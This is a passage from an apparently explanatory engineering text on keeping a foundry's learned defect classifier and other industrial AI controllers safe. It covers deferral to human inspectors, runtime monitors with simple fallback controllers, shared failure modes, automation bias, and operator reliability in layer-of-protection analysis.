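The foundry does the same with good castings and the label "good". The line releases a casting if only "good" remains and holds it if only "defective" remains. If both labels remain, or neither, the inspector decides. The guarantee holds even with a poor classifier, but the inspector then has to decide on more castings.

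Defective castings must be treated separately, because a guarantee that the set contains the correct label for 95% of all castings would give little assurance about the 2% that are defective. The guarantee for defective castings is also an average over many possible sets of reference castings. With the foundry's own 99, the true miss rate could easily be 7% or 13%, and it exceeds 10% for nearly half of such sets. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%, the foundry could use 103 defective castings and set the threshold at the sixth-lowest score, which matches the earlier test that allowed five misses in 103.

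An uncertainty wrapper is a separate program that works around the classifier without changing it. It sorts inputs into groups using measurements such as light, blur or oil on the surface, and uses test results to set an upper limit on the error rate for each group. Suppose the classifier misses none of 299 defective castings in good light and three of 29 in dim light. The wrapper can then calculate, with 95% confidence for each group, that the miss rate is below 1% in good light and below about 25% in dim light. The line can use these limits to send dim photographs to the inspector.

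The wrapper also checks whether an input lies within the operating domain, for example by comparing the part number with the production order. The wrapper depends on someone choosing the right measurements. If condensation on the lens hides cracks and nothing measures it, the wrapper puts foggy photographs in the good-light group. If 20 groups each have a limit set at 95% confidence, one limit is likely to be wrong.

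Detection of unfamiliar inputs is meant for conditions that nobody listed. It is necessary because a classifier that has only the classes "good" and "defective" cannot output "neither", and may assign a p of 0.001 to a photograph of a glove. A common approach measures how far a new photograph is from its nearest neighbours in the training data, using the features that the network has learned.

The foundry could set the alert to trigger on 1% of familiar photographs, which would add about ten reviews a shift. But it can't estimate what share of unfamiliar photographs the detector catches, because nobody can draw a random sample of everything unfamiliar. Tests with oily castings and other products show only how well it detects those. A new type of hairline crack may change only a few pixels and go undetected, while a harmless new conveyor belt may trigger an alert on every part. An alert can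 send the casting to the inspector or block the decision.

### When both miss the same defect

The shift in the table above assumes that the inspector misses 10% of the defects among doubtful castings, the same rate as in ordinary production. That is too optimistic if the inspector and the classifier struggle with the same castings, such as those with a shallow crack under a film of oil, or if the classifier has learned the inspector's blind spots from the labels.

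If the inspector missed three of the eight doubtful defects, as in the earlier example, the cost of a shift would rise from €1,340 to about €2,440. Having the classifier hold every doubtful casting without review would cost almost €1,000 less. Holding the castings becomes cheaper than reviewing them once the inspector misses more than about 13.5% of the defects in this group, which is close to the inspector's normal miss rate.

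Some defects never reach the inspector because the classifier is confidently wrong about them. A deferral rule that relies on the classifier's uncertainty cannot catch these errors. Even if the inspector checked every release, defects that both the inspector and the classifier miss would still get through.

The foundry can measure the overlap by running blind trials on castings that the classifier labels with low confidence, rather than on ordinary ones. At eight defects a shift, collecting 103 would take about 13 shifts. For types of defect that both the expert and the classifier miss, it may be better to use an X-ray or a dye that makes cracks visible, because these give information that the photograph lacks.

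### Does the pair outperform the better of the two?

According to Wu and colleagues, choosing between two deciders can outperform the better one alone only if each is better on some inputs. If the inspector is at least as accurate as the classifier on every casting, the classifier can save time but cannot improve accuracy. The gain depends on how often the decider that is weaker overall does better, and by how much. The selection rule must also recognise the inputs where this happens.

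Experiments show that such gains are possible. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert from the answers that about 50 people had given for each of 10,000 small images. The expert alone was right 95.2% of the time. Pairing it with a classifier raised this to 96.3%, which removed about a fifth of the errors. The classifier handled just over half the images and was right on 99.2% of them. The gain depended on how the system chose between the two, because a simpler method that compared separately trained confidence scores reached only 95.1%, no better than the expert alone.

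The gain also depends on how good the classifier is. In closely related tests on the same images, Mozannar and Sontag deliberately used a weakened network with 90.5% accuracy. They note that a well-tuned network of this type can reach 96.2%, almost exactly what their network and expert scored together. A foundry could likewise find that spending money on a better classifier improves accuracy as much as a deferral rule does.

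In Madras and colleagues' experiment with an unreliable expert, the best pairings of expert and software beat either one alone, even though the expert was less accurate overall than the software. Zhang and colleagues found the same on four collections of images, whatever share of the work the person took. However, their simulated person's mistakes depend only on tiredness, so images that confuse the software are no harder for the person than any others, which rules out shared errors from the start. Mozannar and Sontag's test is more convincing on this point because its simulated expert errs on images that real people found difficult.

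None of these experiments had a person making live decisions alongside the software. Real inspectors may behave differently when every casting they receive is a doubtful one. They might become more careful or start rejecting everything. The foundry therefore has to compare the inspector alone, the classifier alone and the pair on its own castings. Because a single miss costs €500 and the pair's expected advantage over the classifier is only €140 a shift, it would take about 40 shifts for that advantage to be twice as large as its statistical error.

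## How does the system stay safe when the software fails?

Tests and deferral rules make the classifier fail less often, but a camera cable can still come loose, a computer can restart mid-shift, and an answer can arrive after its casting has passed the gate. The fourth sub-claim in the foundry's case is that the fallback, which takes over at such moments, works.

If the camera fails for one hour of an eight-hour shift, about 125 castings arrive during the outage, of which 2.5 are defective on average. If the gate stays in the release position, these misses cost €1,250 and exceed the two escapes that the foundry allows for the whole shift. Holding every casting costs about €610 in false alarms, and a review by the inspector costs about €390. The gate should therefore swing to the hold position by itself, for example with a spring, whenever the PLC has no fresh command to release. The inspector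 can then check the castings in the hold bin.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

A spring is a sufficient fallback for a gate, but software that moves a machine or runs a continuous process needs a more capable one. A common design is the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller, often a learned one, proposes each action, and a runtime monitor checks the proposal or the state of the machine. If the check fails, a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over, sometimes just to stop the machine.

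Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides, describes the complex part of the design as better but less reliable than the simple part, which is highly reliable. The slides draw on the work of Lui Sha, who in a 2001 article questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust. Butler and Finelli had already raised this doubt about separately written programs. Sha proposed backing up a complex program with a simple one instead.

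Engineers therefore no longer need 342 years of failure-free testing for the learned software, because its failures reduce performance rather than safety. The strict limit now applies to the monitor, the simple controller and the switch between them, which engineers can assess with conventional methods.

The design works only where checking safety is easier than achieving good performance. A few lines of code can check whether a vehicle is too close to a wall. The foundry uses a classifier to find cracked castings because no such simple check exists, so a monitor at the inspection point can check only the conditions under which the classifier made its decision, such as whether the photograph is new, the light is within range and the answer arrived in time.

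The monitor also has to keep running when the learned software crashes. Nesti and colleagues run both on one computer but separate them with a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into virtual machines with their own processors and memory. The neural network runs under Linux, where response times vary and attackers have many ways in. Sensing, monitoring and a simple controller run in the other virtual machine, where timing is predictable. If the network's answer arrives late, the system treats it as a failure and the simple controller takes over. They tested this on a small rover and on a pendulum that a motor must keep upright, which leaves very little time to react. They report that in both tests the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned software.

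### The last recoverable state

Suppose learned software drives a truck that carries the foundry's castings to the warehouse at 2 metres per second. The brakes slow the truck by a = 1 metre per second every second, so stopping from a speed v takes a distance of v²/(2a), which is 2 metres at full speed. If the truck is moving at full speed with a rack 1.5 metres ahead, its state is still safe, because it has not hit anything, but no longer recoverable, because a collision is certain.

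The monitor therefore needs to know the recoverable region, which engineers also call the region of attraction. This is the set of states from which the simple controller can bring the machine to a stable condition without breaking a safety limit on the way. Let x be the current state, u the action that the learned software proposes, and x′ the predicted state after one control period with that action. If A is the recoverable region, the switching rule is

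apply u if x′ lies in A; otherwise, switch to the simple controller now.

Suppose the monitor checks the truck ten times a second, and the truck travels 0.2 metres between checks. The truck can still stop when it is 2.1 metres from the rack. A monitor that checked only the current state would let the software continue, find the truck at 1.9 metres on the next check, and brake too late. The truck would hit the rack at about 0.45 metres per second. A monitor that follows the rule calculates in advance that the truck would be at 1.9 metres, rejects the proposal and brakes at once, and the truck stops 10 centimetres short of the rack.

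Every action that passes the check leads to another recoverable state, so the simple controller always starts from a state it can handle. This assumes that the truck started in a recoverable state and that the prediction is correct. A wet floor that halved the braking force would double the stopping distance to 4 metres, and brakes that took 0.3 seconds to engage would add 0.6 metres. Engineers therefore have to calculate the recoverable region for the worst floor and the slowest brakes the operating domain permits.

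*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) creates a margin with two nested regions. The high-performance controller is allowed to run only while the state is in the inner region. Once the state leaves that region, a backup must take over before it leaves the outer one.

### The cost of a cautious monitor

For most machines, engineers cannot calculate the recoverable region exactly, so they look for a smaller region that they can prove is recoverable. Overestimating the region would be dangerous, but the smaller it is, the more often the monitor interrupts software that is working correctly.

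In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues reduce these interruptions for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. Whether the robot can recover from an error depends on the curve it is following. A single region that covers all curves would be very small, so they calculate a separate one in advance for each range of curvature. During operation, the monitor uses only the regions for curves that the robot could meet while it recovers. It can also choose from several simple controllers, for example with different speeds, and accepts an action if at least one of them could recover from the result.

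The check is fast enough for a small robot, taking 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The team tested the design in an idealised simulation, in a more realistic one and on a physical robot, and reports that it kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when the high-performance controller had learned by imitation. They needed the realistic simulation to find out how far ahead the monitor has to predict, because predicting one step ahead is guaranteed to be enough only if the robot moves exactly as the equations describe.

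Returning control requires a stricter condition than taking it away. If both used the same boundary, a robot near it could switch controllers many times a second. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching between controllers can itself make a machine unstable. Jäger and colleagues return control only when the robot is well inside a small region around its path.

One alternative to Simplex is a safety filter, which changes each unsafe action as little as possible. However, it may have to solve a difficult optimisation problem in every control period, and near the boundary it can turn on and off so quickly that it wears out motors and valves. Another alternative is blending, which gradually mixes the two controllers' commands, but these can cancel each other out. If the learned software steered left around a pillar and the simple controller steered right, the average would take the truck straight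 into the pillar.

A truck can also avoid many emergency stops by slowing down early. At 1 metre per second it needs half a metre to stop, a quarter of the distance it needs at full speed. *Runtime Safety Engineering* (2026) analyses a warehouse robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second. The basic design it describes does not slow the robot in proportion to risk. It also cannot detect unfamiliar inputs or drift, show the operator how well the AI is performing, or guarantee that safety-critical commands arrive.

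### A robot arm near a worker

Unlike a rack, a worker may step in any direction, so a monitor near people has to consider every place the person could reach. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for robots that learn to work with people, includes a monitor that calculates which positions the person and the robot could reach and rejects any robot trajectory that could lead to a collision. After a rejection, the robot follows the last trajectory that passed the check. The monitor runs in a faster loop than the learned software, which chooses a new action only about every 200 milliseconds, because a single check for such a long interval would have to be very restrictive.

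In its standard mode, the monitor stops the robot before an imminent collision. The robot couldn't hand someone a tool in this mode, because it has to come into contact with the person to do so. For such tasks, the monitor has a second mode that slows the robot down instead.

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, and the Japanese company Hitachi measured the drawbacks of this kind of protection. The institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a simulated robot arm that moves a workpiece to a target position while a worker enters its workspace in different ways. The arm learned to plan its movements by trial and error, which does not guarantee that a planned movement is safe. The engineers reviewed a list of general AI risks, identified those that applied to the arm, and chose countermeasures.

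Together, the countermeasures form an "AI Safety Envelope" around the learned software. Fraunhofer IKS calls the three kinds self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking. The project description does not define them, but the names suggest they guard the software against bad inputs, watch its condition and test its outputs. The design follows a pattern from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety.

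The team ran 10,000 scenarios and counted how many ended safely and how many ended with the workpiece at its target. Each countermeasure made the arm safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone, which suggests they deal with different risks. But the arm completed fewer tasks, partly because the envelope sometimes intervened when the learned software would have finished safely.

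Fraunhofer IKS calls the loss of productivity acceptable but gives no rates, so a plant manager cannot tell how many tasks are lost for each collision avoided. The accompanying paper, *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026), concludes more cautiously that its results "indicate" that the measures are effective. Even if all 10,000 simulated scenarios had ended safely, the test formula would only put the rate of unsafe runs below about 3 in 10,000. If a worker entered the cell 50 times a shift, that would still allow one unsafe encounter about every 67 shifts, assuming that real workers behave like the simulated ones.

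### Cooling a data centre

Google put a learned controller behind similar safeguards in a real plant in 2018. From 2016, software that Google developed with DeepMind, its AI company, recommended settings for the pumps, fans and other equipment that cool its data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports energy savings of around 40% in the cooling systems at that stage. But the operators found that applying the recommendations took too much effort, and Google let the software control the cooling directly. DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman said that, as far as the company knew, nobody had used an autonomous industrial control system on this scale before.

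*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes AI software that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the software receives readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how possible actions would affect energy use. It discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against the operators' limits. The software then sends the best action from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits before carrying it out.

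If the software breaks a safety limit anyway, the plant automatically makes a smooth transition to a neutral state. The conventional control rules remain available as a backup, and operators can switch to them at any time.

Going to a neutral state after a violation would be too late for the truck. It can work for cooling because a building warms up slowly, provided the limits leave enough margin before servers are damaged. The backup also has to keep the cooling running, because switching everything off, the obvious safe response for a press or a saw, would let the servers overheat.

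Google reports that the savings grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months. Gamble and Gao say that the company accepted smaller savings to keep the software within a narrow range of conditions, and planned to widen the range later. They do not say how often the local system rejected an action or how often the plant left AI control. Without those numbers, an outsider cannot tell whether the safeguards prevented many accidents or were hardly ever needed.

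### When standstill is dangerous

A safe state is a condition of the machine or plant in which no one is in danger. For the casting line and the truck, this is standstill, and the simplest way to reach it is to cut the power. In other systems, cutting the power can be dangerous, because a magnet crane would drop its load and a chemical reactor that produces its own heat may need its stirrer and cooling most when something has gone wrong.

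Humanoid robots are an extreme case, because they fall over without power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres at Siemens, in which a Unitree G1 walks between two stations carrying small cubes. A light curtain guards the cell's open side. If someone interrupts the beams or presses the emergency stop, a safety PLC sends the robot a stop command by radio. The robot then has to stop and stay balanced on its feet.

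In a Siemens reference design for ordinary machines, two heavy-duty switches called contactors stop the machine by cutting its power. Their calculated rate of dangerous failure is about 1.45 per billion hours. In the humanoid cell, the robot's balancing software performs the stop instead, running on a computer without a safety rating. No one has established how often that software fails dangerously. Ding and colleagues could assess the light curtain and the PLC with established methods, but they do not claim certified safety for the whole cell.

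Stopping also takes time, and most of it passes inside the robot.

| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 |
| Safety PLC processes it | 15–40 |
| Radio link transmits the command | 30–39, with an upper limit of 192 |
| Robot receives the command | 5–20 |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 |

Ding and colleagues estimate that the robot takes about 1.1 seconds to stop in the worst case. That total is consistent with the radio link's usual delay, but with the upper limit of 192 milliseconds it would be closer to 1.3 seconds. The standard for placing light curtains assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so a person could cover between 1.8 and 2 metres before the robot stops, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. The standard also adds extra distance for a hand reaching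 through the beams, and the robot may be walking towards the person at the same time.

The robot cannot simply stop faster. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, it has to finish the step first, and stopping too abruptly could make it fall on the person the stop is meant to protect. Unlike a machine without power, which stays safe by itself, the stopped robot is safe only as long as its balancing software works.

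The team interrupted the communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. The design can work, but 12 trials only support a failure rate below about 22%. A plant that cannot reach its safe state by cutting power therefore needs much stronger evidence for its fallback than a plant that can.

### Stop, recover, replan, call a person

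A safe stop solves the immediate problem but leaves a robot standing in an aisle. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) describe four fallbacks for when no action proposed by the learned software passes the safety check. The robot should try them in order until one succeeds.

| Fallback | What the robot does | A version for the casting line |
|---|---|---|
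| Stop | Brakes in a way that engineers have verified in advance | The gate holds the casting |
| Recover | Backs up to the last position from which it had an acceptable action | The camera takes a second photograph |
| Replan | Considers more actions over a shorter period | The line repeats the photograph under a spare lamp |
| Escalate | Asks a person to take control and saves the data for analysis | The inspector judges the casting |

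Stopping comes first because it gives the other fallbacks time to work. The last fallback depends on whether a person can take over in time, which is a separate problem.

In this design, the learned software ranks the possible actions, but a conventional program has the final word on which ones are acceptable. The test results support that choice. In 600 simulated episodes, the full system completed 7 percentage points more tasks than a version with the safety check alone. But while the learned part became better at predicting collisions, it still missed 14% of them, compared with 21% before. (The paper says that it compared these miss rates "at matched recall", which is puzzling, because recall is normally the share of cases that a predictor does not miss.)

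Zhong and colleagues want developers to report how often a robot reaches each fallback, alongside its collision rate, because a robot that stops constantly may be safe but is not useful. Suppose the camera software on the casting line fails on 100 castings every shift, a tenth of the total, and the gate holds them all. If these are an ordinary mix of castings, a shift with the inspector and the classifier costs about €1,700 instead of €1,340. Escaped defects fall from 1.8 to about 1.6, so in a report that counted only escapes, the fault would look like an improvement.

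How often the fallback is needed also affects safety. If a learned controller needs the fallback twice a shift, and the fallback fails once in 10,000 attempts, both fail about once in 5,000 shifts. If the controller deteriorates and needs the fallback 20 times a shift, both fail about once in 500 shifts, even though the fallback is as reliable as before. A safety claim about the fallback is therefore incomplete without a limit on how often the plant may need it.

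People should not try to reduce that limit regardless of the effect on safety. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned software, treats dependence on human help as one measure of autonomy but warns that withholding necessary help can undermine safety. An engineer could halve the number of calls to the inspector by making the checks less strict, so it is better to record whether each intervention was necessary. Engineers can check this by repeating a simulated run without the monitor or, on the casting line, by examining the held castings.

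### When the monitor misses the same thing

A monitor that uses the same sensors as the software may share its blind spots. In Nesti and colleagues' design, the protected part of the computer reads the sensors and passes the data on, so a false reading can cause errors in both the learned controller and the monitor. Separating the two programs protects the monitor from crashes and attacks in the other part, but not from sensor faults such as a dirty lens. Zhong and colleagues say that any guarantee they offer excludes sensor blind spots, loads missing from the robot's model, and objects that change shape.

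Even a small overlap between the software's failures and the monitor's can greatly reduce the protection the monitor provides. Suppose each fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on one input in a million. Engineers who assess duplicated safety hardware allow for failures with a shared cause, and Ding and colleagues cite a cautious assumption that these make up 10% of failures. If a tenth of the software's failures also affected the monitor, both would fail on about one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often. There is no reason to expect the hardware figure to hold for a neural network and its monitor, and the overlap could be much larger if both learned from the same photographs.

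Learned monitors need particular attention. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) points out that many of the programs that check a model's output are themselves learned and make mistakes, so the protection is only as reliable as each checker. The paper studies language models in education and care, but the point also applies to factories.

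The most reliable remedy is a monitor that measures something different. A light curtain stops the machine when anything blocks its beams, even if a camera would not recognise the object as a person. The humanoid robot also had a laser scanner that stopped it in front of obstacles. Ding and colleagues left this scanner out of their safety argument, partly because no one had shown that it was independent of the other safeguards.

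A frozen camera at the casting line would be a good test of independence. Suppose it keeps sending the same photograph of a good casting. The classifier returns a low defect score every time, the light appears to be within range, and the answers arrive promptly. A detector of unfamiliar inputs also finds nothing unusual, because the photograph looks like those in the training data. The gate would then release every later casting. A light barrier in front of the gate can prevent this at little expense if the PLC releases a casting only when the photograph was taken as that casting passed the barrier.

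Before the classifier takes over any decisions, engineers should cause such faults on purpose. They can unplug the camera, replay an old photograph, smear oil on the lens, delay the classifier's answers and cut the connection to the PLC, each time checking whether the gate moves to the hold position. The oily lens is the hardest fault to detect, since the photographs keep arriving on time and may be only slightly blurred. To catch it, the foundry can send a casting with a known crack through the line at the start of every shift and stop automatic release if the classifier misses the crack.

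## Can a person take over when asked?

Many fallbacks end by asking a person who may have been busy with something else to take over. This person has to notice the alert, understand the situation, and have the skill, authority and time to deal with it.

| Condition | How it can fail | A check at the casting line |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed alert | It arrives among dozens of others, or someone has switched it off | Trigger the camera alert without warning and time the inspector's reaction |
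| Understood situation | The person has not followed the process and looks for the wrong cause | Ask the inspector which castings nobody has judged yet |
| Skill | The person has not done the task by hand for months | Slip known defects into a period of manual inspection |
| Authority | Stopping the line requires a manager who has gone home | Have the night shift stop the line in a drill |
| Time | The process becomes dangerous first | Compare the slowest drill with the time the hold bin takes to fill |

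If each condition held in 98% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 90%.

The casting line is an easy case because held castings can wait. One arrives about every 29 seconds, so if the inspector takes ten minutes to get there, about 21 castings will be in the bin. At 20 seconds per casting, the inspector would then catch up in about 23 minutes. A reactor that has lost its cooling is a harder case because it keeps getting hotter while the operator works out what happened.

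### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of automation* that automation erodes the human skills it relies on in an emergency. Operators stay skilled by making routine decisions, and they get less practice once software makes those decisions for them. They still have to step in when the software fails, which tends to happen in unusual and difficult situations. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) stresses that she meant mental skills as well as physical ones. According to *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025), another of her ironies is that reliable automation can hide an operator's shortcomings.

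Suppose that after a year in which the classifier made most of the decisions, the foundry's inspector misses 20% of defects instead of 10%. The classifier's own record would not show this decline. If the classifier then fails for a whole shift, four defects escape instead of two, and the shift costs about €4,100 instead of €3,100.

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which people who have lost skill become less able to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents and concludes that supervision itself weakens the abilities it requires. Some evidence comes from aviation, where a study cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that cockpit automation erodes airline pilots' fine motor skills. But a foundry cannot use that finding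 to estimate how quickly its inspectors lose the ability to spot cracks, so it has to measure that itself.

### Control-room operators and an AI assistant

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students, and the analysis covers 87 of them. The first group had only a basic alarm system. The second also had alarm prioritisation, the third had both alarm prioritisation and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of these plus an AI assistant that detected faults early, described their likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

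In two simpler faults, which affected tank pressure, the group with the assistant reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone. The hardest fault caused a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for the 18 minutes a colleague in the plant would need to repair the cooling. Here the assistant made almost no measurable difference, except that its users acknowledged more alarms. It is unclear whether that is good, because the paper treats frequent acknowledgement as better alarm management in one place and as a possible sign of poor perception in another.

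Alarm prioritisation, a much simpler tool, did reduce errors during the flood (p = 0.034). The evidence is weak because Amazu and colleagues ran nearly 100 statistical tests, and about five would reach the 5% significance threshold by chance. The experiment is also of little use for understanding operators who lose situation awareness (their grasp of what the process is doing and will do next) over hours of quiet monitoring, because the two simpler faults began only a minute after the start.

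### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias leads people to miss problems that the software does not flag and to act on its wrong advice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed this over-reliance to how people divide their attention. If so, telling a busy operator to be more careful will not help much.

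*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts on a familiar task, estimating whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, before and after they received advice from software. In 560 assessments, they switched to the software's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. The paper puts automation bias at 7% (38 of 560), but the 560 include assessments in which the software was right and this mistake was impossible. If the software had been wrong in a quarter of the assessments, the rate among those would be 27%. Time pressure did not make the mistake more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

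People's behaviour can also change while their average accuracy stays the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that recommendations made people more inclined to say yes without making them better at telling cases apart. On the casting line, an inspector who misses 2 defects and wrongly holds 20 good castings makes 22 errors, which cost €1,100. If the classifier's advice shifted this to 4 misses and 18 false alarms, the inspector would still make 22 errors, but they would cost €2,090.

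A language-model agent's work is harder to check than a verdict on a casting. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals half an hour to build a statistical model with an agent. They chose a task in which the agent's default solution contained a circular error that made its results look excellent. Of the 15 people who produced a model, 11 left the error in. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid work. Those who trusted the agent more felt more confident, but their work was no better. This was a small study of office work, but an engineer who approves an agent's corrections to a milling machine faces a similar problem.

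### Deciding before or after the advice

A common recommendation is for people to decide before they see the software's decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the known remedies for automation bias, and some earlier experiments support it. In one, veterinary radiologists agreed with the software less often if they had decided before seeing its decision.

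Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite. They asked 298 people online to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The simulated software was right about 11 students and wrong about four. About half the participants saw its advice immediately, while the others decided first, then saw the advice and could change their minds. People who decided first were significantly more likely to end up agreeing with wrong advice (β = 0.46, p = 0.001, or roughly 1.6 times the odds, assuming the usual coding). Explanations listing the three facts that best supported the software's prediction made no significant difference to this.

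Participants in the two-step group were right 67% of the time before they saw the advice. The final accuracy of all participants was 73%, the same as the software's, so having a person make the final decision did not improve accuracy. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had put time into a first decision were more open to the advice.

The result depends on only four wrong predictions, and the participants were non-professionals who faced no consequences. An experienced inspector might defend a correct first decision more firmly. Still, the foundry cannot assume that asking the inspector to decide first will prevent automation bias. It can use the two-step procedure during trials, as Spillner and colleagues propose, to record how often a person changes their mind and in which direction. A questionnaire about trust cannot replace this record, because participants' stated trust correlated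 only weakly with how often they followed the advice (r = 0.25).

### How much credit an operator earns

The process industry uses numerical estimates to decide how far a plant may rely on its operators. In layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), engineers estimate how often something goes wrong, then multiply that frequency by each independent safeguard's probability of failure. Suppose a reactor's cooling fails once in ten years, the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in 100. The reactor would rupture about once in 10,000 years. If the operator instead failed to respond half the time, it would rupture about once in 2,000 years.

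HSE, the British regulator for workplace safety, gives one in ten as the typical failure rate for operators responding to alarms in a well-designed system. It accepts a lower rate only where a company has taken exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training, and keeps reviewing them. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports that some companies assume the operator's response doesn't reduce risk at all, while others assume it reduces risk as much as a hundredfold.

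In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, Bridges (2017) thinks that many companies are too reluctant to rely on operators, but he attaches strict conditions to the tenfold credit. The alarm and the response must not share a component with another safeguard, and the operator needs a written troubleshooting guide. The operator should be able to diagnose the problem, fix it and get out of danger in at most half the time the process allows. This response time should also be longer than five minutes for work from the control room, or ten minutes for work out in the plant. The process must therefore allow more than 10 minutes for control-room work or 20 minutes for work in the plant, which rules out a robot cell and most decisions that people have to make within seconds.

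Bridges also wants the plant to prove its figure with drills, perhaps one per operator per alarm each year, and to audit the records. By the formula used to test the classifier, the plant would need 29 drills without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a response fails less than one time in ten. A crew of ten would take about three years to complete them, and the result would be an average for the crew rather than a figure for any one person. Operators will probably also do better in a drill they know is coming than in a real emergency.

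Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, adds that a 90% success rate requires a working instrument and an alarm that nobody has disabled. Sometimes two people have to respond correctly, for example one in the control room and one at a valve. If each independently succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed only 81% of the time.

### Why 19% of the errors remain

The same arithmetic applies when a monitor checks the software and an operator deals with its alerts. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of the software's errors and the operator corrects 90% of those flagged. Together they correct 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the errors. The remaining 19% consists of 10% that the monitor missed and 9% that it flagged but the operator didn't correct. Although each safeguard misses only a tenth of the errors that reach it, the two together reduce errors only about fivefold. Even if the monitor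 flagged 99% of the errors, almost 11% would remain.

False alerts make the result worse. Suppose the software makes 1,000 decisions, ten of them wrong, and the monitor flags nine of the wrong decisions and 5% of the 990 correct ones. The operator then receives about 59 alerts. An operator who judges 90% of alerts correctly fixes about eight of the nine flagged errors but changes about five correct decisions to wrong ones. About seven errors remain, compared with about two if there were no false alerts.

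### How many alarms a person can handle

The calculation assumes that the operator has time to consider every alert. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* explains that EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarm systems, recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson gives similar figures from the US standard ISA-18.2, in which one alarm per ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable and two are the most an operator can manage. According to Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips*, people can handle ten alarms in ten minutes only briefly, and only if the alarms are simple.

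Plants have often exceeded these limits. The table includes figures from HPOG, a human-performance group for the oil and gas industry, for Esso's Longford plant in Australia and an unnamed petrochemical plant.

| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Recommended average in normal operation | 1 |
| Manageable maximum in normal operation (ISA-18.2) | 2 |
| Typical process operator, from the 2001 source that Müller and colleagues cite | 8 |
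| Petrochemical plant before a clean-up | 10 |
| The same plant afterwards | 7 |
| Longford during one incident (8,500 alarms in 12 hours) | 118 |

Nine alarms caused 85% of the alarm activity at the petrochemical plant, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, but the alarm rate fell by only 26%. According to HPOG, operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute in an emergency quickly abandon the alarm list.

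These limits are also a useful check on a deferral rule. The foundry's classifier sends the inspector 200 doubtful castings a shift, or about four every ten minutes. That is reasonable for someone whose only job is to judge castings. If the castings triggered alarms for a furnace operator with other work to do, the rate would be twice the manageable maximum.

### Approval is not a second check

According to Bridges, if an operator's error starts a chain of events, the analysis may not assume that the same operator will correct it, because the cause of the error, such as fatigue, overload, inexperience or a faulty instruction, may still be present. Suppose an operator approves a wrong setpoint that the software has recommended, and an alarm sounds 20 minutes later. By this rule, the analysis may not count the approval and the response to the alarm as two safeguards and assume that both fail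 only one time in 100.

Advice from software adds another shared cause of failure. An operator who accepted the software's explanation of the process will tend to interpret the alarm to fit it, for instance by blaming a faulty sensor. If an operator who wrongly approved the setpoint also misread the alarm half the time, both safeguards would fail one time in 20. Bridges also generally doesn't count an alarm as independent of the control system that displays it. A fault in that system could both produce the wrong setpoint and keep the alarm from sounding.

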